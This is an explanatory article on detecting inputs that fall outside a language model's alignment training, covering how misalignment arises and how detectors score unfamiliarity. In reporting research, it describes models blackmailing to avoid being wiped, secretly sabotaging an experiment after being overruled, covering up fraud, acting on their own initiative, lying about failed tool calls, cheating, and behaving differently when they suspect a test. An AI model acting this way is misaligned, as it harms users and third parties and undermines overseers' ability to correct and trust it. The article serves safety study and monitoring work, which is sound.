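# Detecting inputs that fall outside the coverage of a model's alignment training

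## What does it mean for an input to fall outside alignment training?

Developers train a large language model, a neural network that continues text, in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and picks up grammar, facts and the habits of many kinds of writer. In alignment training, developers fine-tune the network on a far smaller set of situations so that it helps with ordinary requests, declines to assist with serious harm and reports truthfully what it has done. Many deployed systems add a guard model, a separate classifier that learns from conversations labeled "safe" or "unsafe" and then judges new ones.

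Alignment training uses a finite set of situations, and users present the model with situations outside that set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the attempt to identify those situations. A detector scores an input or a whole conversation for how unfamiliar it is, and the surrounding system responds cautiously when the score is high.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrated the problem of inputs unlike the training data with a fictional cleaning robot. A robot that learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors may do damage with them in an office, and one that has never encountered a pet may try to wash it with soap. The paper set two goals that still apply when a system is used on a different distribution from the one it was trained on. The system should often perform well there, and it should be one that "knows when it is performing badly",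 so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. The paper treated how to respond after detecting a shift as a separate question, since in an emergency there may be no time to ask anyone.

### Familiar compared with what?

The textbook definition of distribution shift compares whole distributions. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a difference between P(X, Y) in training and P(X, Y) in use, where X is the input and Y is the correct output. In the mildest case, P(X) changes but P(Y | X), the right answer to any given input, stays the same. This happens when a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings is used in a noisy room. A single input is in-distribution if it resembles draws from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not.

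A detector, however, has to judge inputs one at a time, and the definition is imprecise for single inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* by gradually brightening an image classifier's test photographs. The classifier's accuracy is 93.7% on the original photographs and falls to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9% as the images get brighter, but it is unclear at which step the images leave the distribution. Guérin and colleagues conclude that only the training images are indisputably in-distribution, and that the experimenter chooses where to draw any other boundary.

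Language models have several bodies of training data, so we also have to choose which one to compare an input with. Suppose a user asks an assistant to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list, and the software tool the model calls returns an error.

- Against the pretraining data this is probably familiar, since the web is full of error messages.
- Against the alignment data it may be new. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, the vast majority of the alignment data was ordinary chat with no tool use in it.
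- Against a guard model's training data the answer can be different again. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, describe a training set in which tool calls do appear but always succeed, so the request is familiar and only the error is new.

One conversation, three answers. "Out-of-distribution" is therefore an incomplete phrase until someone names the reference set, the collection of examples that defines "familiar".

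For questions about alignment, the pretraining data is usually the wrong reference set. Feng and colleagues concede that some of the failures they test are not OOD for pretraining, but argue that models mostly learn which behaviour is wanted after pretraining. This seems right, because a model can be trained on many stories about blackmail without learning that it should not blackmail people. Pretraining still affects what a model does where alignment training gives too little coverage. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that the model then falls back on whatever its pretraining data made likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, also points out that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goal or the form of the interaction changes.

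### New is not the same as uncovered

The set that matters most for safety is coverage, meaning the situations in which alignment training reliably produces the intended behaviour. Coverage can be wider or narrower than the training examples, and Kutasov and colleagues found both. Their tests put a model in charge of a task and offered it an unethical shortcut, such as sabotage. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar scenarios, all showing the assistant declining the shortcut, only reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. A much smaller set of chats, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, reduced it to roughly zero, although those chats involved no tools and offered the model no unethical shortcut.

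So novelty and failure need separate axes.

| | Intended behaviour | Unintended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | An everyday question gets an accurate answer | An everyday question gets an answer that flatters the user and endorses a false belief |
| **New input** | A harmless question in Swahili, a language missing from the reference set, gets a good answer | A tool call fails for the first time, and the assistant tells the user that it succeeded |

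An OOD detector sorts conversations by whether they differ from the training data, but the developer needs to know whether the model behaves as intended in them. Guérin and colleagues measured how much these two classifications can disagree for images, where each picture has one right label and errors are easy to count. They call the set of inputs on which a classifier is correct its scope, and they tested how well a perfect novelty detector would find inputs outside that scope. They could simulate one because they knew which images came from the familiar test set and which came from one of 27 OOD sets. Some of the OOD sets showed objects that the classifier had no label for, so it was wrong on every image in them. Even when the novel images came from these sets, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors across two network designs, because the classifier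 also makes mistakes on familiar images. When the novel images were altered by blur, brightness or deliberate attack, the detector missed more errors and rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Better novelty detection can't fix this, because the simulated detector already identified every novel image.

### Ordinary prompts with unusual responses

In the flattery example, only the reply is unusual. Feng and colleagues build this distinction between unusual prompts and unusual replies into their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). Four of its seven sets of failures have unusual prompts: jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat safety training; two kinds of deception about tool calls; and coding questions that receive insecure code. The other three take prompts from the same source as the training data and change only the final response. In one,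 the assistant is extremely sycophantic. In another, it tries to steer the user's life, a behavior modeled on the 2023 episode in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife. In the last, the assistant notes in its written reasoning that it may be under evaluation and plans around that.

A detector that scores only the prompt can act before the model starts writing, but it has no information about the three response sets. To catch those, the detector must also score the response, so it has to wait until the model has written some of it.

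It is even harder to tell whether an input falls outside alignment training when the model is used as an agent. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that feeds it information and turns its output into actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, contrast two versions of one situation. In the test version, a short paragraph tells the model that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. In the deployed version, the model receives a workspace with colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade, and a folder of deployment instructions. Each item is ordinary, but together they may describe a situation that has no counterpart in alignment training, and both the model and any detector have to infer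 that situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young add that outside companies can put the same model into scaffolds its developer never saw, so training in one scaffold does not establish how the model will behave in another. An agent's actions also affect what it reads next, so it can start with familiar inputs and reach unfamiliar ones through its own actions.

### Why no one can observe coverage directly

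One might hope to map coverage by testing. The obstacle is partly arithmetic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. They also point out that a query does not simply succeed or fail. It has an elicitation probability, the chance that a response sampled from the model shows the bad behaviour, and this is often small without being zero. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

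1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Suppose every query has a failure probability p of one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries then has about a 1% chance of producing any failures, whereas a million queries in deployment will produce about ten. The columns of the table above are therefore a simplification, because the same input can land in either one by chance.

Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probabilities of the worst queries in a small test and project how the highest probability will grow as queries accumulate. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. But the method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and OOD inputs violate that assumption.

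Even the best-placed developers face this problem. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes an audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions based on some 2,100 scenarios, and calls the inability to characterise very rare behaviours an inherent limitation of behavioural testing. Running more sessions would not entirely solve it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young warn that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

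### Stand-ins for data that outsiders lack

A developer can at least compare a new input with its own alignment data, but outside researchers usually cannot. Anthropic describes the training data of Mythos 5.1 as a "proprietary mix" of web text, public and private datasets and synthetic data, and describes the alignment stage in one sentence. The survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the scarcity of out-of-distribution research on language models mainly to the size of the training corpora, which makes it impossible to say precisely what a model was not trained on. Researchers have worked around this in three ways, each of which uses a substitute for the real training data.

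Feng and colleagues trained their own monitors on 85,164 conversations labeled safe or unsafe and 533,620 general instruction-following examples, deliberately leaving out their seven kinds of failure. They then used a language model to check samples of the data for those failures. It usually flagged less than 1% of examples, and most of those flags were mistakes. The researchers therefore know what their training data lacks, but not whether a commercial model, whose alignment data covers many more kinds of failure, has the same gaps.

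*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) instead trains a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of machine-written children's stories with essentially no spelling mistakes, and then inserts typos into its inputs. The typos are almost certainly new to the model, and the share of misspelt words sets the size of the shift. The drawback is that this setup is far from anything people deploy.

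A third approach is to argue by analogy. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that read both images and text, measures how much its images overlap with the training corpora of open models. It estimates with 95% confidence that at least 90% of these models have an overlap of 5% or less, and uses this as part of its argument that the images are also OOD for closed models. The step from open to closed models is weak because a closed model's private training data may not resemble the data used for open models.

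### Counting catches and false alarms

Whatever the reference set, a detector scores each conversation, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system flags a conversation. For example, a hypothetical batch of 10,000 conversations might include 100 that contain an alignment failure.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment failures** | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| **Harmless conversations** | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

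Recall is the share of true failures that the detector flags, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Even with a 1% FPR, 99 of the 139 flags are false alarms, because harmless conversations far outnumber true failures. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the FPR, so a recall figure means little without the corresponding FPR.

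The FPR depends on which harmless conversations are counted. Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of safe, *in-distribution* conversations exceed it. This convention is sensible, but it doesn't determine how often the detector flags the harmless out-of-distribution conversations in the bottom left of the earlier table. If 100 of the 9,900 harmless conversations above were in Swahili, all 99 false alarms could be among those 100 and the FPR would still be 1%.

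AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If three failures score 9, 6 and 3 and two harmless conversations score 5 and 2, the failure scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few failures at a 1% false positive rate.

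Experiments also differ in whether they count new inputs or failures as positives, so their AUROCs measure different things. When Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors in 54 image tests, the detectors ranked differently at spotting new images than at spotting the classifier's errors.

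## Does alignment training fail on inputs it did not cover?

A detector of unfamiliar inputs is worth running only if models misbehave more often on inputs that their alignment training covered poorly. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued in *Jailbroken* (2023) that this is one of two reasons jailbreaks work, and called it mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand and answer requests in forms it never learned to refuse. They doubted that larger models would solve this problem, because a more capable model understands new forms of request that safety training must then cover. The other reason they gave, a conflict between the training to be helpful and the training to be safe, does not depend on unfamiliar input.

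Much newer models still show the pattern. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic reports that the model reliably refused direct requests for help making controlled substances, but occasionally complied with equivalent requests in another form.

People who write jailbreaks deliberately look for gaps in a model's alignment training. But Kutasov and colleagues, whose work on Claude's safety training was mentioned in the previous section, studied failures in which nobody had asked the model to do anything harmful.

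### Why did Claude 4 resort to blackmail?

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies as agents in fictional workplaces. In one scenario, the model works through a company's email and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, and that Kyle is having an affair. Claude 4 sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations:

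- Alignment training had accidentally rewarded behaviour like this.
- Training for other purposes, such as improving the model's skills, had damaged its conduct as a side effect.
- Alignment training, with almost no tool use in it, had left a gap, and the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way much science fiction would, with a machine that fights for its survival. They call these inherited expectations the pretraining prior.

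Kutasov and colleagues found that in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was still quite high under the name Claude. They think that another name detaches the model from the character that alignment training shaped, which gives the pretraining prior more influence. This result is awkward for anyone building a detector, because changing a name barely changes the text.

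If the pretraining prior drives the behaviour, changing the prior should change the behaviour even when the later fine-tuning stays the same. To test this, the researchers took a model fresh from pretraining and trained it on 14 million tokens of machine-written fiction about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other test scenarios. They then gave this model the same generic chat fine-tuning as a comparison model that had not been trained on the stories. The stories reduced misbehaviour significantly. A larger collection, which added documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have), cut the misbehaviour rate on the blackmail test from 65% to 19%.

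Kutasov and colleagues also tracked alignment during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model tries out responses and training strengthens those that score well. Alignment improved, even in a baseline model that had received none of the special documents. They take this as evidence against both rival explanations. It does count against the idea that alignment training was rewarding blackmail, because more of that training should then have made the model worse. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that skills training was to blame, because these runs used only environments aimed at harmlessness and included no skills training.

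The success of the stories doesn't show which explanation is right either, since good examples could counteract a bad tendency whatever its cause. A gap in coverage is the best supported of the three explanations, but the experiments don't rule out a contribution from skills training.

### Distance from training did not predict failure

As the previous section mentioned, training on near-copies of the tests helped only a little at first, even though training on the missing situations is the obvious way to close a gap. In many of those training transcripts, the assistant simply ignored the unethical option.

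The researchers then generated new responses to such scenarios, this time giving the model temporary instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training. In the new transcripts, the assistant made the same choice as before but was more likely to reason about the ethics of that choice before making it. Training on the best version of these transcripts reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

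The table gives the rates for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, plain responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, responses with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, responses with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
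| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is evidence against a simple link between novelty and failure. The near-copies are closer to the tests than the advice is by any ordinary measure, yet it took 28 times as much near-copy data to match the advice.

To make the advice data, Claude wrote dilemmas (one about a copyright dispute over AI-generated content) based on sections of the constitution, drafted an answer to each, and then rewrote the answer using the relevant section. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewrite, the misalignment rate rose from about 1% to 19%. The rewrite changes only the answers, so a detector that compares the text of a new prompt with the training prompts would give the blackmail scenario the same score for both models, despite their different misalignment rates.

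Distance from the training examples did matter for models trained on near-copies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. The small advice set also produced a better-behaved model than the largest set of near-copies on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misconduct. How far good behaviour extends beyond the training examples depends on what the model learns from them, so the same unfamiliarity score can mean a high risk of failure for one model and a low risk for another.

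Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice works because it teaches reasons along with actions. The model's written reasoning is consistent with this. Before the extra training, it typically described blackmail as "an ethical gray area" and went ahead. Afterwards, in the example they print, it compared five options, rejected blackmail as a violation of Kyle's privacy, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate company decision. But they say they cannot fully explain why several of their methods work, and they ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models. A rate near zero on three kinds of test also does not rule out failures that no one has thought to test.

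In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in newer models from six companies. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment and its managers have overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one of 20, while the other ten models never did so in 200 runs in total. Several of those ten did intervene without permission, but they told the team. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models, because the researchers adjusted the scenario while testing it on some of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even so, models behaved very differently in the same scenario, so a list of "uncovered" situations compiled for one model may be wrong for another.

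### New tools and new interfaces

If Claude 4's problem was a lack of training with tools, a little exposure to tools should help. Kutasov and colleagues started from reinforcement learning environments in which a user makes a harmful request or attempts a jailbreak, usually with a short or absent system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the conversation begins). They left the user's message unchanged but added longer, more varied system prompts and definitions of tools that were no use for the request. Models trained on a mixture of the old and new environments improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, although they had never needed a tool in training. Kutasov and colleagues call this gain "small but significant" in their results and substantial in their introduction. They made both changes together, so how much of the gain came from the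 unused tools is unknown.

Alignment training seems to leave a similar gap when a model operates a computer through a graphical interface. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes a small pilot in which an automated auditor gave the model a simulated computer with a word processor and a spreadsheet program. The model cooperated with some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer when it worked only through text. In one case it put instructions for making a chemical weapon into a spreadsheet, and in another it helped with the accounts of what was clearly meant to be a violent gang. Anthropic concludes that its standard alignment training is "likely less effective" in graphical settings, and it found similar results for the earlier Opus 4.5.

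This looks like mismatched generalization, but without a cleverly worded prompt. The harm is as easy to recognise in a spreadsheet as in a chat window, so the setting probably explains the difference. However, the pilot was small, and Anthropic excluded it from the audit's main scores. Newer models may do better. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Opus 5 cooperates with misuse less than any other model it tested, but this overall result doesn't show whether the difference between text and screen has disappeared.

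### Models that suspect a test

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations, and recent models often suspect that they are in one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In one of its tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Models don't always write such suspicions down. The Institute found that Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation in only 2.3% of interactions, yet when shown two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it answered correctly 80% of the time.

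Tests may understate how often a model fails on unfamiliar inputs, because the model may behave better when it thinks it is being checked. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some evidence for this. When one added line in the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The same line hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 53% of runs instead of 57%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, on a single environment, and calls it very tentative.

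In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a difference in the other direction. All six models they tested did worse in safety evaluations than in similar situations from real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. True and false descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions. Some test failures may therefore occur because models wrongly guess what the tester wants.

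A model can also do real damage because it believes it is in a simulation. During a security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) re-created the episode in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

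Developers don't yet have a reliable way to correct for any of this. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic used interpretability tools to link awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse.

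The central comparisons in Kutasov and colleagues' study are less vulnerable to this problem than the absolute rates. All the models in the table faced the same tests, and Claude Sonnet 4 finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it could not have recognised the scenario from its pretraining data. It could still have detected that the situation was artificial, and one kind of training might have improved this ability more than another.

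### Gaps that more reasoning cannot close

Good training data can help a model generalise far beyond the examples it contains, but it can't ensure that the model generalises correctly everywhere, because the same data can fit several rules equally well. Suppose a robot learns to make coffee in a kitchen where the counter holds only mugs and ingredients. In its first real kitchen, a vase is in the way. Breaking the vase might be bad, unimportant or, if the owner wants to get rid of it, welcome. All three are consistent with the robot's training data, so it can't find the answer by studying that data more carefully. It needs new information, which it could get by asking the owner.

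The developer could add vases to the training kitchen, but the robot will meet other objects in other homes, including some that do not exist yet. The goal itself can also be ambiguous. If a game-playing agent always finds a coin next to the right-hand wall during training, it cannot tell whether it is supposed to reach the coin or the wall.

A language model has an advantage over this robot because it has read a lot about vases and about how people feel when someone breaks them. This is presumably part of why 3 million tokens of advice were so effective. But knowing what people generally value is not always enough to determine what an assistant should do when two of its duties conflict.

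In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations of such a conflict, an agent works on the laptop of a founder who is closing a company and wants to send investors a final figure. The files show a suspicious payment to the founder and a lawyer's instruction not to send any figure yet. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notices and later removed the payment from the records at the founder's request. In another, it refused to send them. In a third, it first helped, then passed information to the lawyer and warned investors on its own initiative, after the founder had told it to stop.

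Lynch and colleagues regard both the cover-up and the unauthorised disclosure as failures. GPT-5.5 was able to recognise the fraud, and did so in two of the three runs, but it had no stable answer to what an assistant should do about a dishonest user. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's alignment data includes cases of this kind. If it doesn't, the founder's laptop fell outside the training's coverage, as the vase did, and a model that stopped to ask someone with authority would have done better than one that chose between loyalty and disclosure by itself.

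### Failures that have other causes

Several kinds of failure after release are not caused by unfamiliar inputs, and an OOD detector offers little protection against them. Although developers would not knowingly release a model that misbehaved in training, later misbehavior does not always mean that something has changed.

Some faults already appear during training. Developers may notice a fault and fail to fix it, or the fault may be so rare that it never appears in their tests. Training can also reward the wrong behavior. A model may learn to exploit flaws in how its work is scored (reward hacking), and it will then do so on the tasks most similar to its training. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect advice data or stories about well-behaved AIs to prevent reward hacking when the training environments encourage it.

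Other harms arise even when every individual response looks acceptable. Selling when prices fall may be sensible for any one trading agent, but if many agents do it together, they can cause a crash. Privacy harms can arise in a different way, when a model recites someone's personal details by reproducing a passage from its training data word for word.

A model can also fail because an input resembles its training data. In 2024 researchers published an experiment in which a fictional company, Jones Foods, wanted Claude to play down concerns about animal welfare, and they released many of the transcripts. Anthropic believes that those transcripts ended up in the training data of Claude 4. When testers used the format of the experiment to ask an early version of Claude Opus 4 about animal welfare, the model referred to instructions from Jones Foods that no one had given it. An early version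 of Opus 4.6 sometimes invented the same instructions but always declined to follow them, and the problem was much rarer in the final version. An OOD detector that used Claude 4's training data as its reference set would probably have rated the testers' prompt as familiar, because the data contained so many like it.

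## How is an input scored for unfamiliarity?

Before a detector can rate the Jones Foods prompt as familiar or unfamiliar, its builder has to take five steps:

1. Choose a reference set. Feng and colleagues, for example, use the safe conversations in their training data and leave out the unsafe ones.
2. Choose a representation, which turns each text into numbers.
3. Fit a model of the reference set to those numbers. It can be as simple as an average and a measure of spread.
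4. Score a new input by how badly it fits that model.
5. Set a threshold above which the system flags the input.

Published formulas differ in sign, but in everything below a higher score means a less familiar input.

### Turning text into numbers

The simplest representation of a text is a single number, the probability that a language model assigns to it. A sentence embedding keeps more information by representing the text as a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. These are computed by an encoder, a network that places texts with similar meanings close together. The encoder can be separate from the monitored model, so embeddings don't require access to that model. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses three public encoders. Embeddings computed this way contain no information about how the monitored model will handle the text.

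Hidden activations contain some information about whether an input is unfamiliar. They can come from the monitored model or from a guard model that processes the same conversation. A network produces a list of activations for every token at every layer, so the detector's builder has to pick a layer and combine its activations across tokens. The usual way is to average them, as Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) did in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*.

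Averaging a text's tokens can erase what makes the text unusual. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example with two tokens per text and two numbers per token. Every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the texts average to about (0, 0), so no score based on the average can separate the two groups, even though their individual tokens differ.

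Hofmann and colleagues replace the plain average with several weighted averages and learn the token weights for each. They tested this on a model that summarises BBC articles, using texts from four other sources as the unfamiliar inputs. The average AUROC was 0.99, compared with 0.88 for a plain average scored by Mahalanobis distance. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, instead scores each token position separately and keeps the highest score.

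Scores based on activations can also miss unfamiliar inputs, because training gives a network no reason to preserve differences that don't matter for its task. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Because the training hadn't required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, its activations for the two overlapped heavily, and Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. A guard model that has learned only to separate polite chats from abusive ones might likewise produce much the same activations for honest and dishonest reports of a tool error.

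### Sparse autoencoders

A single activation is hard to interpret because it usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one input. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the two steps as

z = f(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = g(W₂z + b₂).

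Here h is the list of activations, z is the list of features, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from z. The functions f and g are simple and fixed in advance. Training adjusts the weights W and b to make ĥ as close as possible to h, without changing the language model.

Without a constraint that keeps z sparse, the network could spread the information over all the features. A top-k SAE enforces sparsity directly by keeping the k largest features and setting the others to zero. For example, with 65,000 features and k = 50, the SAE must describe each input's 4,000 activations using only 50 features. This constraint tends to produce features that each represent one recognisable concept, such as legal language or Python errors. Researchers identify a feature's concept by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*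 (2026), interpretability is the main attraction for detection, since a reviewer can look up which concepts were active on an input.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) also uses a very simple score, the number of SAE features that are active on the new input but were never active on any reference example. If a customer-service bot's reference set never activates the feature for chemical synthesis, the first synthesis question adds at least one to the count. But the count is zero when an input only combines features from the reference set in a new way. For example, a failed tool call followed by a cheerful confirmation might score zero because it activates only a feature for error messages and a feature for good news, both of which are common separately.

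Johnston and colleagues tried many pairings of representation and score on models they had trained to answer some questions by a faulty rule. Whether a detector worked depended much more on the task than on the formula. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance on activations correlated closely with those for the SAE count (r = 0.99) and for local outlier factor, a neighbour-based score (r = 0.97). They correlated less closely (r = 0.60) with the results for a detector that measured how much each part of the network contributed to the answer. So replacing one formula with another on the same activations may improve detection very little.

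### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. For a text of T tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)).

A four-token text with token probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which the introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) says a model may approach on long passages it has memorised.

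Feng and colleagues build a detector by fine-tuning a language model to predict whole safe conversations, including the user's messages. Conversations unlike those in this reference set should have higher perplexity under the fine-tuned model.

Averaging over tokens causes trouble here too. Suppose each token in a 200-token conversation has probability 1/2, giving a perplexity of 2. If five tokens instead have probability 1/1000, the perplexity rises only to about 2.3, well within the normal variation between conversations. Feng and colleagues observed this dilution in their tool-call tests, where the lie takes up a few words. Perplexity worked better on extreme flattery, because the unusual wording runs through the whole reply.

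Perplexity can also be low for gibberish. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) points out that once a token has appeared 20 times in a row, a language model will reasonably predict it again. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) found that repeated passages lower perplexity and that punctuation can change it considerably. They also found that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, presumably because the model has little context for the first few tokens.

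Length distorts other scores as well. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested a score based on activations that separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530, so most of the apparent success had come from a difference in length between the two groups.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

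Some texts are improbable for reasons unrelated to the reference set, such as rare names or sheer length. A likelihood ratio tries to cancel these out by comparing two models:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x),

where p_base is the probability of the text under the pretrained model and p_tuned is its probability after fine-tuning on the reference set. A rare surname lowers both probabilities, so it has little effect on the ratio. What remains is mostly the effect of the fine-tuning.

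Suppose a long legal document has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under a base model and 10⁻³⁰ under a version fine-tuned on legal documents. A short joke has probabilities of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻²². The fine-tuned model gives the joke a much higher probability than the document, so likelihood alone wrongly ranks the joke as more familiar. Dividing the base model's probability by the fine-tuned model's gives 10⁻¹⁰ for the document and 100 for the joke, which correctly ranks the joke as less familiar.

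Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, found this pattern in real data. They used newsgroup posts as the familiar texts and much shorter sentences from film reviews as the unfamiliar ones. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, raw likelihood ranked almost every pair the wrong way round (AUROC 0.008), while the ratio achieved an AUROC of 1.000.

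The ratio relies on the base model to give a sensible probability to unfamiliar text, which it fails to do when the text hardly resembles natural language. On text-message spam, which often contains deliberate misspellings, the same model's ratio scored 0.866, while plain likelihood scored 0.960. The ratio may also do poorly on jailbreaks that use odd spellings or encodings.

Short questions are also difficult to score. Zhang and colleagues tried to use a model fine-tuned for mathematics to separate competition problems from general-knowledge questions in a reading-comprehension set. Scoring only the question gave an AUROC of 0.21. Scoring the model's answer gave 0.64, because the model tends to do pointless arithmetic when the question is not about mathematics. Of the four variants they tried, only scoring the answer alone stayed above chance in all six pairings they report, although another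 variant did better on the mathematics model.

For an assistant, the obvious ratio is a response's probability under the pretrained model divided by its probability under the aligned one. A high ratio is ambiguous because alignment training often deliberately lowers the probability of bad responses. The response could be far from anything in the alignment data, or it could closely resemble something the developer trained the model to avoid.

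### Mahalanobis distance

With embeddings or activations, each text becomes a point in a space of many dimensions, and the natural measure of unfamiliarity is distance from the reference set. Ordinary distance from the average ignores the fact that the reference set varies more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

Here z is the new point, μ is the mean of the reference set, and Σ is its covariance matrix, a table of how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together.

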